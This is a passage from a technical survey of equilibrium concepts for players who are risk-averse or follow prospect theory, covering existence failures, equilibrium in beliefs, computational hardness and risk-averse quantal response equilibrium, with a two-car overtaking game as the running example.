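The last term is variance that neither action has on its own, and it arises because the player does not know which of two different means the coin will select. The mixture is therefore worth the weighted average of the two actions' values, minus $\gamma\, r(1-r)(10c-1)^2$. Unless $c = 1/10$, this is less than the value of the better action. At $c = 1/10$ both means are 0.9, but heads has a variance of 7.29 and tails only 0.09, so the row player chooses tails.

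The row player thus never mixes. If the row player always plays heads, the column player, who still maximises expected payoff, plays tails, and if the row player always plays tails, the column player plays heads. In either case the row player then wants to switch. The game therefore has no equilibrium, however small $\gamma$ is, even though only one player is risk-averse.

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the row player is indifferent between the two actions at $c = 1/4$, where each is worth 0.731, but a fair coin toss between them is worth only 0.675. The only best responses there are $r = 0$ and $r = 1$, so the row player's best response jumps from one to the other as $c$ rises past 1/4. The column player is willing to mix only at $r = 1/2$, which is never a best response for the row player. A player who maximises expected payoff would accept every value of $r$ at the point of indifference, including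 the $r = 1/2$ required for equilibrium.

Crawford used a zero-sum game of the same shape, in which the row player wins $a$ for one match and $b$ for the other. If $a$ and $b$ differ and at least one player strictly dislikes mixing, there is no Nash equilibrium. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose heads half the time, because neither can change the distribution of payoffs by deviating.

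Quasiconcavity is enough for an equilibrium to exist, and linearity is not needed. Quasiconcavity means that a mixture is never worse than the worse of its two parts, so a mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Some risk-averse criteria are quasiconcave even when they count all chance, including the player's own randomising. The entropic measure, for example, ranks lotteries as an expected-utility maximiser would, so a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either.

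CVaR fails this test. In the game above with $\alpha = 0.95$ and $c = 0.14$, heads and tails are each worth 0.85 and the fair coin is worth 0.64, and again there is no equilibrium.

### Almost no mixed equilibria survive

*When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) argues that games with mixed equilibria are the exception, so a small change to the payoffs would not generally restore an equilibrium in a game that lacks one. A game is in general position if no two actions of the same player ever give that player the same payoff distribution, whatever the others do. The paper proves that in such a game, a player whose criterion is strictly convex uses a single action in every equilibrium. Strict convexity means here that a mixture of two different payoff distributions is always worth less than the weighted average of their values. The theorem follows because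 a mixture worth less than the average of its actions is worth less than the best of them.

A game is in general position if, for example, no two of a player's actions have the same payoff, so tiny random errors in the payoff table would almost certainly put a game in general position. Fiat and Papadimitriou add that a large random game has an equilibrium in pure strategies with probability about $1 - 1/e$, or 63%. The other 37% would have no equilibrium at all.

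The theorem does not cover the mean-variance criterion, which is an important case. Mavronicolas and Monien (2015) point out in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* that this criterion is not strictly convex in this sense. If two different lotteries have the same mean but different variances, the variance of a mixture of them is just the weighted average of their variances.

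*Private and Third-Party Randomization in Risk-Sensitive Equilibrium Concepts* (Brautbar, Kearns and Syed, 2010) studies two-player games with mean-variance players. It proves that if every payoff is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the game has no equilibrium in which either player mixes. A mean-variance player mixes only if all the actions in the mixture have the same mean and the same variance. Equal means already determine the opponent's probabilities, so the variances can be equal only by coincidence, as they are in Matching Pennies, where each player wins or loses 1.

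Pure equilibria are unaffected, because a player who faces certain outcomes only adds variance by mixing. The two-car game therefore keeps its two equilibria in which one car overtakes and the other stays. The symmetric equilibrium disappears for every $\gamma > 0$, because its two actions have equal means but very different variances. This leaves no prediction of what drivers will do when they cannot settle who goes first.

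### Mixed strategies as beliefs

Under Nash's definition, players are as uncertain about their own choice as everyone else is, which Crawford calls "somewhat counterintuitive". His remedy, equilibrium in beliefs, reinterprets the probabilities in a mixed strategy as what each player expects the other to do. Formally, it is a pair of beliefs $(P, Q)$ such that $P$ is a probability distribution over the row player's best responses to $Q$, and $Q$ is one over the column player's best responses to $P$. The best responses do not have to form a convex set, because no player has to randomise.

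In the heads-or-tails game with $\gamma = 0.1$, the column player believes that the row player chooses heads with probability 1/2, and the row player believes that the column player chooses heads with probability 1/4. The row player is indifferent between heads and tails, picks one, and bears only the risk from the column player's choice. The column player's probability of heads is 0.25, up from 0.10 in the Nash equilibrium for expected payoffs, because the row player needs better odds to accept a gamble between 9 and 0.

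Crawford proves that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if the players' preferences are continuous. If preferences are also quasiconcave, equilibria in beliefs and Nash equilibria are the same. Brautbar and colleagues give a short proof of existence for players who dislike mixing. They replace each player's criterion with the average of its values for the single actions, weighted by the player's own probabilities. The new criterion is linear in those probabilities, so a Nash equilibrium exists. Each action a player uses in this equilibrium is at least as good as any other single action. Under the original criterion, mixing is never better than the best single action, so each of these actions is a best response under that criterion too.

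The same method gives the two-car game a symmetric solution again. Staying is worth $5(1-q) - 25\gamma q(1-q)$ and overtaking $20(1-q) - 50q - 4900\gamma q(1-q)$, so the drivers are indifferent when

$$15 - 65q = 4875\,\gamma\, q(1-q).$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, each driver believes that the other overtakes with probability 0.028.

The remedy requires players to hold the same beliefs about each other, and each to know what the other believes. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends an earlier result on such conditions from expected-utility maximisers to a large class of other preferences. The theory also does not predict which best response a player chooses.

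A third party can supply the randomness instead. In a correlated equilibrium, someone draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and nobody gains by disobeying. Brautbar and colleagues prove that one always exists if players dislike mixing in the convex sense, because the players themselves never randomise. The proof needs continuous preferences. Crawford's game has no correlated equilibrium either if players value a gamble at the average of its best and worst possible payoffs, a discontinuous preference that Fiat and Papadimitriou mention.

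Correlation can also make everyone better off. In a version of Chicken, a game much like the two-car game, two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other 7. Brautbar and colleagues find an equilibrium for mean-variance players in which each drives on with probability 1/4, independently of the other, and each receives 5.06 on average. If a third party instead tells both to swerve with probability 3/5, and otherwise picks one to drive on, they never crash and the average rises to 5.4.

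These players judge risk only after hearing their instructions. If a fair coin decided which of the two cars may overtake, each driver's payoff would be certain once the coin had landed. But a driver with $\gamma = 0.1$ who judged the arrangement before the toss would face a payoff with mean 10 and variance 100, and would value it at 0.

### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

Fiat and Papadimitriou claimed that deciding whether a game between mean-variance players has an equilibrium is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. They built a two-player game from a logical formula. If some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula, the players can settle on that assignment in equilibrium. If not, they end up in a copy of Crawford's game, which has no equilibrium.

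Mavronicolas and Monien found gaps and errors in this proof. They report that Fiat and Papadimitriou agreed, and believed that the proof could be repaired but had not repaired it. Mavronicolas and Monien then proved hardness themselves. Their players minimise a cost, valued as its mean plus a risk term that is never negative and is zero only when the other players' choices cannot change the cost. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is strongly NP-hard, that is, hard even when all the numbers in the game are small, in two settings:

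- Each player has only two actions, but there are many players. The risk term is the variance, the standard deviation, or a concave sum of even moments of order up to eight. The proof uses scheduling games, in which players choose between two links and pay for each other player on the same link.
- There are only two players, but they have many actions. The risk term is $\gamma$ times the variance or the standard deviation, for any $\gamma > 0$. The result also holds for a weighted average of the mean-plus-variance criterion and the expected-utility equivalent $\big(E[\text{cost}^k]\big)^{1/k}$ with $k \ge 2$, as long as the first has positive weight.

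The two-player result is a special case of a more general theorem. The theorem applies to any criterion of this kind under which all the actions in a best response have the same expected cost, given three technical conditions. One of the conditions is that a version of Crawford's game has no equilibrium.

The hardness result is about the worst case. In a two-player game with random payoffs, mixed equilibria almost never exist for mean-variance players, so checking the payoff table for pure equilibria is enough to decide whether an equilibrium exists. The hard games are those with exact ties between payoffs.

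### Two ways of leaving out one's own dice

The other way to restore existence is to exclude own randomising from the criterion. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, define two versions. Let $\rho$ be a measure for which higher values are better, applied to the chance that comes from opponents and the environment. In the action-by-action version, the player values each action separately and averages the results:

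$$\sum_{a_i} \sigma_i(a_i)\; \rho\big(u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\big).$$

In the aggregate version, the player averages the payoffs first and then values the whole mixed strategy:

$$\rho\Big(\sum_{a_i} \sigma_i(a_i)\, u_i(a_i, a_{-i})\Big).$$

The first expression is linear in the player's own probabilities, and the second is concave if $\rho$ is concave, so equilibria exist in both cases. For players who dislike mixing, an action-by-action equilibrium is the same as Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, because the first expression is the linear criterion in the proof by Brautbar and colleagues.

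The fair coin in the heads-or-tails game, with $c = 1/4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, has a mean of 1.5 and three different variances:

| Chance that counts as risk | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All chance, including the coin | 8.25 | 0.675 |
| Opponent only, action by action | 7.69 | 0.731 |
| Opponent only, aggregate | 3.00 | 1.200 |

The aggregate variance is so low because the two actions hedge each other. One pays when the column player chooses heads and the other when that player chooses tails. A row player who chooses heads 10% of the time has an averaged payoff of 0.9 whatever the column player does. This player therefore bears no risk by the aggregate measure, although the payoff received is still 9, 1 or 0.

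A convex risk measure can be written as a worst case in which an imaginary adversary chooses the probabilities. In the aggregate version, the adversary must choose one distribution for the whole mixed strategy. In the action-by-action version, it can choose a different distribution for each action, so the player's value is the same or lower. Mazumdar and colleagues call aggregate risk aversion the more conservative of the two, but by their own inequality it never assigns more risk to a given mixed strategy.

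In the two-car game, the choice of version matters for mean-variance drivers but not for CVaR drivers. For CVaR drivers, staying and overtaking both have lower payoffs when the other car overtakes, so the same pessimistic distribution is the worst for both, and $q = 3\alpha/13$ either way. Mean-variance drivers with $\gamma = 0.1$ overtake with probability 0.080 in the aggregate version and 0.028 action by action. A driver who overtakes 8% of the time and averages over their own randomising before measuring risk counts only 8% of each extra gain or loss from overtaking, and variance squares that amount.

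### Is it reasonable to ignore one's own dice?

The case for ignoring the risk from a player's own randomising is strongest when players don't actually randomise, and a mixed strategy instead describes a population of drivers or one driver's uncertainty about another. Applying risk aversion to each action separately fits this reading and needs no further assumption.

If a player actually randomises, it is harder to see why the source of the chance should matter. Someone who gets either 9 or nothing is no better off when their own coin decides which. Players who dislike all chance equally would also not toss the coin, because they could pick one of the two actions and avoid the extra variance without giving anything up. Crawford notes that such people would even pay a fee to avoid randomising between options they find equally good.

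Timing is one reason to treat a player's own coin differently from the other player's. Crawford describes an argument by David Kreps and Evan Porteus that people who maximise expected utility can appear to dislike mixtures if they must make another decision before the uncertainty ends. For instance, a driver who has to book a table before knowing the arrival time would prefer not to leave the route to chance. The driver can avoid this problem with their own coin by tossing it before booking, but learns the other driver's choice only on the road.

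The aggregate version needs a stronger defence. Like a quantile of averaged payoffs, it suits an investor who divides money but not a driver who overtakes once. It also requires commitment. At the mean-variance equilibrium of the two-car game, staying for certain is worth far more than overtaking for certain. A driver whose dice come up "overtake" would rather stay, so the equilibrium holds only if the driver is forced to obey them. An action-by-action equilibrium needs no such commitment, because every action that the dice can select is a best response.

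Experiments on choices between lotteries do not settle whether people dislike mixing. In a study by Coombs and Huang that Crawford cites, subjects ranked two lotteries and a mixture of them. 45% of the observations were inconsistent with a linear criterion, and of these, 59% suggested a liking for mixtures and 41% a dislike. Later studies found violations split about equally between the two. Mazumdar and colleagues cite recent work in behavioural economics suggesting that the aggregate version may describe people better than the action-by-action one.

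### Games on graphs

Computer scientists often ask whether an algorithm can find an equilibrium that suits a designer. In *Finding Equilibria*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini study graph games with chance moves. The end point the players reach determines everyone's payoff, and everyone gets 0 if the game never ends. Each player applies a risk measure to their final payoff, taking into account all randomness, including that in their own strategy. The constrained existence problem is to decide whether a given game has an equilibrium in which every player's value lies within a given range.

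In their example, two players can each leave the game with a payoff of 0. If both stay, a third player receives 1 and chooses which of the two gets 1 and which gets −1. If the third player chooses by a fair coin toss, both others expect 0 and have no reason to leave, so there is a Nash equilibrium in which the third player receives 1. Under the entropic measure with any $\theta > 0$, however, the coin toss is worth less than 0 to a risk-averse player, who therefore leaves.

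Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak showed that the constrained existence problem is undecidable for players who maximise expected payoff, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game. Brice and colleagues prove the same for entropic players. This is unsurprising because expected payoff is the limit of the entropic measure as $\theta$ tends to 0. They make the problem decidable for entropic players by restricting the strategies. They also show that an entropic equilibrium always exists if no payoff is negative, so the hard part is finding one that meets the designer's requirements.

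The problem becomes decidable when all players are extreme. An extreme pessimist values a strategy at the worst payoff that has a positive probability, and an extreme optimist at the best. Brice and colleagues prove that the problem is then NP-complete, and that a polynomial-time algorithm solves it if all players are optimists. The main step is to show that if a suitable equilibrium exists, one also exists with finite memory and a short description, which an algorithm can guess and check quickly. If payoffs are non-negative, an extreme equilibrium always exists, and an algorithm can construct one in polynomial time. Brice's thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, adds that the problem for expected payoffs is also undecidable for subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies must remain an equilibrium after every sequence of moves.

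These players are easier to analyse because they care only about which payoffs are possible, not how likely they are. But they are also a much cruder account of behaviour. In the two-car game, an extreme pessimist stays if there is any chance that the other car will overtake, so only the two pure equilibria remain. Two extreme optimists are in equilibrium whenever each overtakes with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because both value the game at 20 even if they almost always collide.

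## Players with prospect-theory preferences

Most people take some risks and avoid others, and prospect theory describes when they do each. Game theorists mostly use cumulative prospect theory, the version Tversky and Kahneman introduced in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not as final wealth.

### The 1992 formulas

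Let $x$ be a gain or loss measured from the reference point. Its value is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

The exponent makes each further unit of gain or loss count a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion and makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain.

Probabilities go through two weighting functions, one for gains and one for losses:

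$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\big(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\big)^{1/0.61}}, \qquad w^-(p) = \frac{p^{0.69}}{\big(p^{0.69} + (1-p)^{0.69}\big)^{1/0.69}}.$$

The probability weighting functions for gains and losses both raise small probabilities and lower moderate and large ones. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.11, and a 95% chance of a gain gets 0.79.

If there are several gains $x_1 < \dots < x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the weight of $x_i$ is

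$$\pi_i = w^+(p_i + \dots + p_n) - w^+(p_{i+1} + \dots + p_n),$$

the weighted chance of getting at least $x_i$ minus the weighted chance of getting more. The weights for losses work the same way, starting from the worst. The value of a gamble is the sum of $\pi_i v(x_i)$ over all its outcomes.

Under the original 1979 theory, which weights each probability separately, people can prefer a plainly worse option. For example, a gamble might pay 9.1, 9.2 and so on up to 10, each with probability 10%. Since $w^+(0.1)$ is 0.186, the ten separate weights add up to 1.86, so the gamble is worth more than a certain 10. The cumulative weights of these gains add up to 1.

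The parameters are medians for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Each student made a long series of choices between a gamble and various sure amounts, and received \$25 whatever they chose. The median sure amounts for gambles on \$100 show the pattern that the theory is known for:

| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Win \$100** | worth \$14 | worth \$78 |
| **Lose \$100** | as bad as losing \$8 | as bad as losing \$84 |

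The average results are \$5 and \$95, so the students sought risk in two cells and avoided it in the other two. They paid more than the average for a small chance of winning and gambled to escape a probable loss. They settled for less than the average when a gain was likely, and paid more than the average to avoid a small chance of a loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Summarising prospect theory as a preference for less volatile options, as people sometimes do, is therefore accurate for only half the table.

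When a gamble could bring either a gain or a loss, loss aversion had the strongest effect on choices. The median student required a 50% chance of winning \$202 to accept a 50% chance of losing \$100.

### The two-car game with reference point 0

Suppose that both drivers use these formulas and regard 0 as the dividing line between gains and losses. A collision is then a loss, and arriving late or early is a gain. The payoffs 5, 20 and −50 have values of 4.12, 13.96 and −70.35. Without probability weighting, a driver is indifferent when

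$$4.12(1-q) = 13.96(1-q) - 70.35\,q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.12$. With weighting, the condition is

$$4.12\,w^+(1-q) = 13.96\,w^+(1-q) - 70.35\,w^-(q),$$

and $q$ is about 0.05. Turning on one part of the theory at a time shows what each contributes:

| Part of the theory in use | $q$ |
|---|---|
| None (expected payoff) | 0.23 |
| Exponent 0.88 only | 0.24 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.12 |
| Probability weighting only | 0.13 |
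| Exponent and loss aversion | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.05 |

Loss aversion and probability weighting each roughly halve the probability of overtaking, while the exponent hardly changes it. As with CVaR, the more cautious drivers do better together, averaging a payoff of 5.34 against 3.85 for Nash drivers. Unlike the mean-variance result, these figures don't depend on the units of payoff, because multiplying every payoff by the same number scales every value by a common factor.

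The answer depends much more on the reference point, which is 5 for a driver who takes an uneventful late arrival for granted, 20 for one who already counts on arriving early, and −50 for one who compares everything with a collision.

| Reference point | $q$, value function only | $q$, with weighting |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

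With a reference point of 20, no outcome is a gain, so loss aversion multiplies all the values equally and drops out of the comparison. Staying means a certain loss of at least 15, and drivers gamble to avoid it, as the students did when losses were probable. They overtake almost exactly as often as Nash drivers, but this is a coincidence. Depending on the reference point, the same formulas therefore give overtaking rates as different as one in twenty and nearly one in four.

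### Nash and correlated equilibrium

Keskin (2016), in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*, defined one correlated and two mixed-strategy equilibria for such players, and proved that equilibria exist in finite games. Phade and Anantharam (2017), in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, state the Nash version as follows. Let $V_i(a_i, \sigma_{-i})$ be the prospect-theory value of the gamble that player $i$ faces by taking action $a_i$ against the others' strategies. In equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises

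$$\sum_{a_i} \sigma_i(a_i)\, V_i(a_i, \sigma_{-i}).$$

This is the action-by-action rule again, so the usual obstacle to the existence of an equilibrium does not arise. This remains true if the reference point depends on everyone's strategies, as long as it changes continuously with them. The two-car solutions above are equilibria of this kind. As with a concave utility function, the pure equilibria do not change.

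In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator again tells each player what to do. For prospect-theory players, obeying must have at least as high a value $V_i$ as any other action, given what the instruction reveals about the other players. Under expected payoff, these conditions are linear inequalities, so the set of correlated equilibria is a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. An average of two correlated equilibria is therefore also a correlated equilibrium.

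Prospect theory breaks this property. In a game that Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*, adapt from Keskin, the row player's payoffs are:

| | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 4.60 | 3.30 | 0 | 1 |
| **Safe** | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The column player is indifferent between all four actions. The row player has reference point 0, a linear value function and the weighting function $e^{-\sqrt{-\ln p}}$, a form due to the economist Drazen Prelec. Risky is worth 2.00 to the row player if the column player mixes equally between I and III, or equally between II and IV. Risky beats Safe in both cases, so each is a correlated equilibrium in which the row player chooses Risky. In the average of these two equilibria, the column player chooses all four actions with equal probability, and Risky is worth only 1.985.

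The set of correlated equilibria can even be disconnected. Phade and Anantharam found a game with three actions per player in which no continuous path of equilibria joins one part of the set to the other. Nash equilibria still lie on the boundary of the set, however, and in games with two players and two actions each, the set is a convex polytope if the reference points are fixed. The two-car game is one such game, and for any fixed reference points it has two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium.

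### What players learn

The shape of the set of correlated equilibria matters for learning. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1997 that players who maximise expected payoff can reach correlated equilibria without a mediator. Each player forecasts the others' actions before every round and chooses a best response to the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, so that, for instance, the others choose I and III about equally often over the rounds in which the forecast is "I or III, equally likely". The long-run frequencies of play then converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

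Prospect-theory players can miss it. Suppose that the column player in the game above goes through I, II, III and IV in order, over and over. The row player forecasts "I or III" in odd rounds and "II or IV" in even rounds. These forecasts are calibrated, and Risky is the best response to both, so the row player always chooses it. Over time the four columns occur equally often, and against that mixture the row player should choose Safe. The frequencies have converged to a point outside the set. (Phade and Anantharam add a third player to give the column player a reason to keep cycling.)

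They prove that play does converge to a larger set, in which the mediator may send any signal, not just a recommended action. In the example, a mediator who tells the row player either "I or III" or "II or IV" can get the row player to choose Risky every time. A mediator who says only "choose Risky" cannot, because the row player would then face all four columns at once. If players maximized expected payoff, the extra information would not change what the mediator can achieve, by the revelation principle. That principle therefore fails for prospect-theory players.

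Learning by regret fails more severely. Players who maximise expected payoff have a strategy that guarantees them no long-run regret at not having replaced one action with another, whatever the others do. Phade and Anantharam prove that in the same game no strategy protects the row player from regret if the column player alternates between ever longer stretches of "I or III" and "II or IV". The best action depends on whether the whole history resembles one of the two mixtures or their average, and the history keeps shifting among these.

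### Black-box strategies

The risk-averse players of the previous section disliked tossing a coin to choose between their own actions, but prospect-theory players may like or dislike it. Phade and Anantharam (2020), in *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, give the example of Alice, who chooses between a 34% chance of \$20,000 and a 17% chance of \$30,000. With plausible parameters, these are worth 969 and 932 to her. If she takes the first gamble with probability 16/17 and the second with probability 1/17, she has a 32% chance of \$20,000 and a 1% chance of \$30,000. She gives the small chance of the largest prize so much weight that the mixture is worth 1,023 to her.

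Alice cannot simply toss a coin. If it told her to take the second gamble, she would prefer the first and switch. She needs a trusted person or a machine that draws the action and carries it out without asking her again. Phade and Anantharam call this a black-box strategy. Combining it with uncertainty about what the other players are doing gives four kinds of equilibrium:

| Equilibrium | Each player uses | What others believe about the player | Always exists? |
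|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | one action | the exact action | no |
| Mixed action (Keskin's) | one action | probabilities over actions | yes |
| Black-box | one black box | the exact black box | no |
| Mixed black-box | one black box | probabilities over black boxes | yes |

The last is in effect Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, but black boxes can also be best responses. All four reduce to familiar ideas when players maximise expected utility.

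The two-car game shows why a symmetric equilibrium of the third kind may not exist. Take the 1992 parameters and reference point 0, and let the other car overtake 5% of the time. Staying is worth 3.27 and overtaking 3.23. But a machine that overtakes 2.5% of the time is worth 3.46, because the driver greatly overweights the 2.4% chance of getting 20. If the other car overtakes more than about 4.8% of the time, the best black box overtakes at most about 3% of the time. Below that threshold, the best response is to overtake for certain. So no black box is a best response to itself, and the game has no symmetric black-box equilibrium. It does have a symmetric mixed black-box equilibrium at $q \approx 0.048$, where each driver is unsure whether the other will overtake for certain or let a machine decide.

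This preference for machines depends on the least reliable part of the fitted curve. The machine in the example has a collision risk of about one in 800, but Tversky and Kahneman recommend their weighting function for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

### Loss-aversion equilibrium

In the two-car game the reference point was an assumption. Shalev (1997), in *Loss Aversion Equilibrium*, a paper published in 2000, makes it part of the solution. Probabilities enter undistorted, and a payoff $x$ is worth

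$$v(x; r) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge r,\\ x - \lambda(r - x) & \text{if } x < r.\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda = 0$ means no loss aversion, and $\lambda = 1.25$ corresponds to the factor of 2.25 above. In a loss-aversion equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response given $r$, and $r$ equals the player's expected value of $v(x; r)$. Players thus compare each outcome with what they correctly expected. Shalev uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that such an equilibrium always exists if the reference point stays fixed during play.

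In the two-car game, the driver's expectation $r$ lies between 0 and 5, so 0 and −50 are losses. The two actions are equally good when

$$5(1-q) - \lambda r q = 20(1-q) - \big(50 + \lambda(r+50)\big)q.$$

The terms with $r$ cancel, which leaves

$$q = \frac{3}{13 + 10\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1.25$ this is 0.12, the same as for loss aversion with a fixed reference point of 0. Solving for $r$ gives $50/13$, the Nash payoff, for every $\lambda$. More loss-averse drivers collide less often and receive more on average (5.28 each at $\lambda = 1.25$), but their greater dislike of bad outcomes exactly offsets the gain.

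That balance is specific to this game. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, players still choose heads half the time in equilibrium, and a player's value is $1/(2+\lambda)$, which falls as loss aversion rises. Shalev also constructs a three-player game in which raising one player's $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 increases that player's value from 0.46 to 0.69. A second player mixes differently as a result, and a third player responds by choosing an action that doubles the first player's possible payoffs.

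An equilibrium may not exist if players update their reference points at every step. In Shalev's example, a person with $\lambda = 1$ can take a job worth 8 or go to business school, with a one-half chance of failing and ending with 0. Graduates can take a job worth 21 or attempt a PhD, which leads to 40 or 10 with equal probability. Before the first choice, school followed by the PhD is worth 8.33, school followed by the job 7, and the immediate job 8. After graduation, the person no longer risks ending with 0 and values the PhD at 20, less than the job. The person will therefore abandon the best initial plan, so no equilibrium exists with this updating.

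### Where the reference point comes from

A player's expectation is only one possible reference point. Shalev (1998), in *Loss aversion in repeated games*, uses the previous round's payoff. *On loss aversion in bimatrix games* compares Shalev's equilibrium with another in which the reference point depends on which actions the players might take, but not on their exact probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman assume that people frame a problem, which includes settling what counts as a gain, before they evaluate it, but say that no formal theory of framing is available.

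Keskin's existence result holds for any continuous rule that assigns reference points, so an analyst is free to choose the rule, and the set of equilibria depends on that choice. In the two-car game, a reference point of 0 can explain drivers overtaking 5% of the time, and a reference point of 20 can explain 23%. The model makes a testable prediction only if something other than the observed play fixes the reference point. Shalev's condition does this, but it assumes that players expect exactly what the equilibrium gives them.

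The degree of loss aversion is uncertain. Shalev cites an earlier study by Fishburn and Kochenberger that found utility almost five times as steep below the reference point as above it. Using a factor of 5 instead of 2.25 would lower $q$ from 0.12 to 0.06 in the loss-aversion equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, each driver's probability of overtaking depends on the other's loss aversion, so both need to know a stranger's loss aversion, which psychologists have trouble measuring.

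The largest gap between the experimental evidence and these games is that the students in the 1992 experiment read the probabilities on a screen, while a driver has to guess what another driver will do. Tversky and Kahneman list evidence that the source of uncertainty matters. People would rather bet on an urn with known proportions of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions, and they often prefer bets in their own field of competence to equally likely bets on chance events. Cumulative prospect theory allows for this by attaching weights to events instead of probabilities. But the equilibrium models above apply one weighting function to every probability, so a driver treats a 5% chance that another driver will overtake exactly like a 5% chance in a lottery.

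## Risk aversion combined with noisy choice

The players described so far follow their unusual criteria without error. People make mistakes, though, and learning algorithms deliberately try actions that look second best. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined an equilibrium for players who choose imperfectly. Thirty years later, Mazumdar and colleagues added risk aversion to it and proved that simple learning rules can find the resulting equilibrium in every finite game if the players are noisy and risk-averse enough.

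### Quantal response equilibrium

A quantal response function turns the expected payoffs of a player's actions into probabilities of choosing them. It is continuous, and a better action always gets a higher probability than a worse one. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), each player's strategy is the quantal response to their expected payoffs given the other players' strategies. Players therefore make mistakes and allow for the mistakes of others.

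The most common form is the logit response,

$$\sigma_i(a) = \frac{\exp\big(U_i(a, \sigma_{-i})/\varepsilon\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(U_i(b, \sigma_{-i})/\varepsilon\big)}.$$

The number $\varepsilon > 0$ is the temperature, measured in the same units as the payoffs. If one action has a payoff $\varepsilon$ lower than another, the player chooses it about 37% as often. At very high temperatures all actions are almost equally likely, and as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0 the player almost always chooses the best one. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a QRE always exists. They also show that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, and that in almost every game this limit selects one Nash equilibrium.

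There are two ways to arrive at the logit formula. In the first, players misjudge each payoff by a random error and take the action that looks best, and errors with an extreme-value distribution produce exactly these probabilities. In the second, players make no errors but maximise

$$\sum_a \sigma_i(a)\, U_i(a, \sigma_{-i}) \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_a \sigma_i(a) \log \sigma_i(a).$$

The second sum is 0 for a pure strategy and lowest when all actions are equally likely, so the term penalizes predictable strategies. At the maximum, $U_i(a, \sigma_{-i}) - \varepsilon(\log \sigma_i(a) + 1)$ must be the same for every action, and solving for $\sigma_i(a)$ gives the logit formula. Reinforcement learning already uses such a term to make agents explore, as *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) notes.

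In the two-car game, overtaking pays $15 - 65q$ more than staying on average, so a symmetric logit equilibrium at temperature 10 satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{15 - 65q}{10}.$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.34$, compared with 0.23 for Nash drivers. Noise moves the drivers' choices closer to 50–50, so both cars overtake 11% of the time and the average payoff drops from 3.85 to 1.03.

No other quantal response function would make two identical drivers more cautious than Nash drivers. If $q$ were below 3/13, overtaking would be the better action, so drivers would choose it more than half the time, which contradicts $q < 3/13$. If $q$ were 1/2 or more, staying would be better, so they would choose it more often than overtaking, which contradicts $q \geq 1/2$. Every symmetric QRE of this game therefore has $q$ between 3/13 and 1/2, so drivers who overtake one time in twenty cannot be noisy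 maximisers of expected payoff.

This prediction depends on the rule that better actions get higher probabilities. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, 2007) showed that a QRE defined by random errors in the payoffs can reproduce any behaviour in any game, even under strong assumptions about the errors. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, 2005) accept that the errors need restricting and propose starting from the response functions instead.

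### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar and colleagues build the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) in three steps. They first average player $i$'s payoffs over that player's own randomising, as in the aggregate version of risk aversion. This average is $u_i(\sigma_i, a_{-i})$ when the other players take the actions $a_{-i}$.

The next step applies a convex risk measure to the chance that comes from the others. Since every such measure is a worst-case mean with a penalty, the player behaves as if an adversary replaced the others' true strategies $\sigma_{-i}$ with a worse distribution $P$, at a cost $D_i(P, \sigma_{-i})$ that grows as $P$ moves away from the truth. The last step subtracts a penalty on predictable strategies, $\varepsilon_i \nu_i(\sigma_i)$, where $\nu_i$ is strictly convex. The player maximises

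$$\min_{P}\Big\{\sum_{a_{-i}} P(a_{-i})\, u_i(\sigma_i, a_{-i}) + \frac{1}{\tau_i} D_i(P, \sigma_{-i})\Big\} - \varepsilon_i\, \nu_i(\sigma_i).$$

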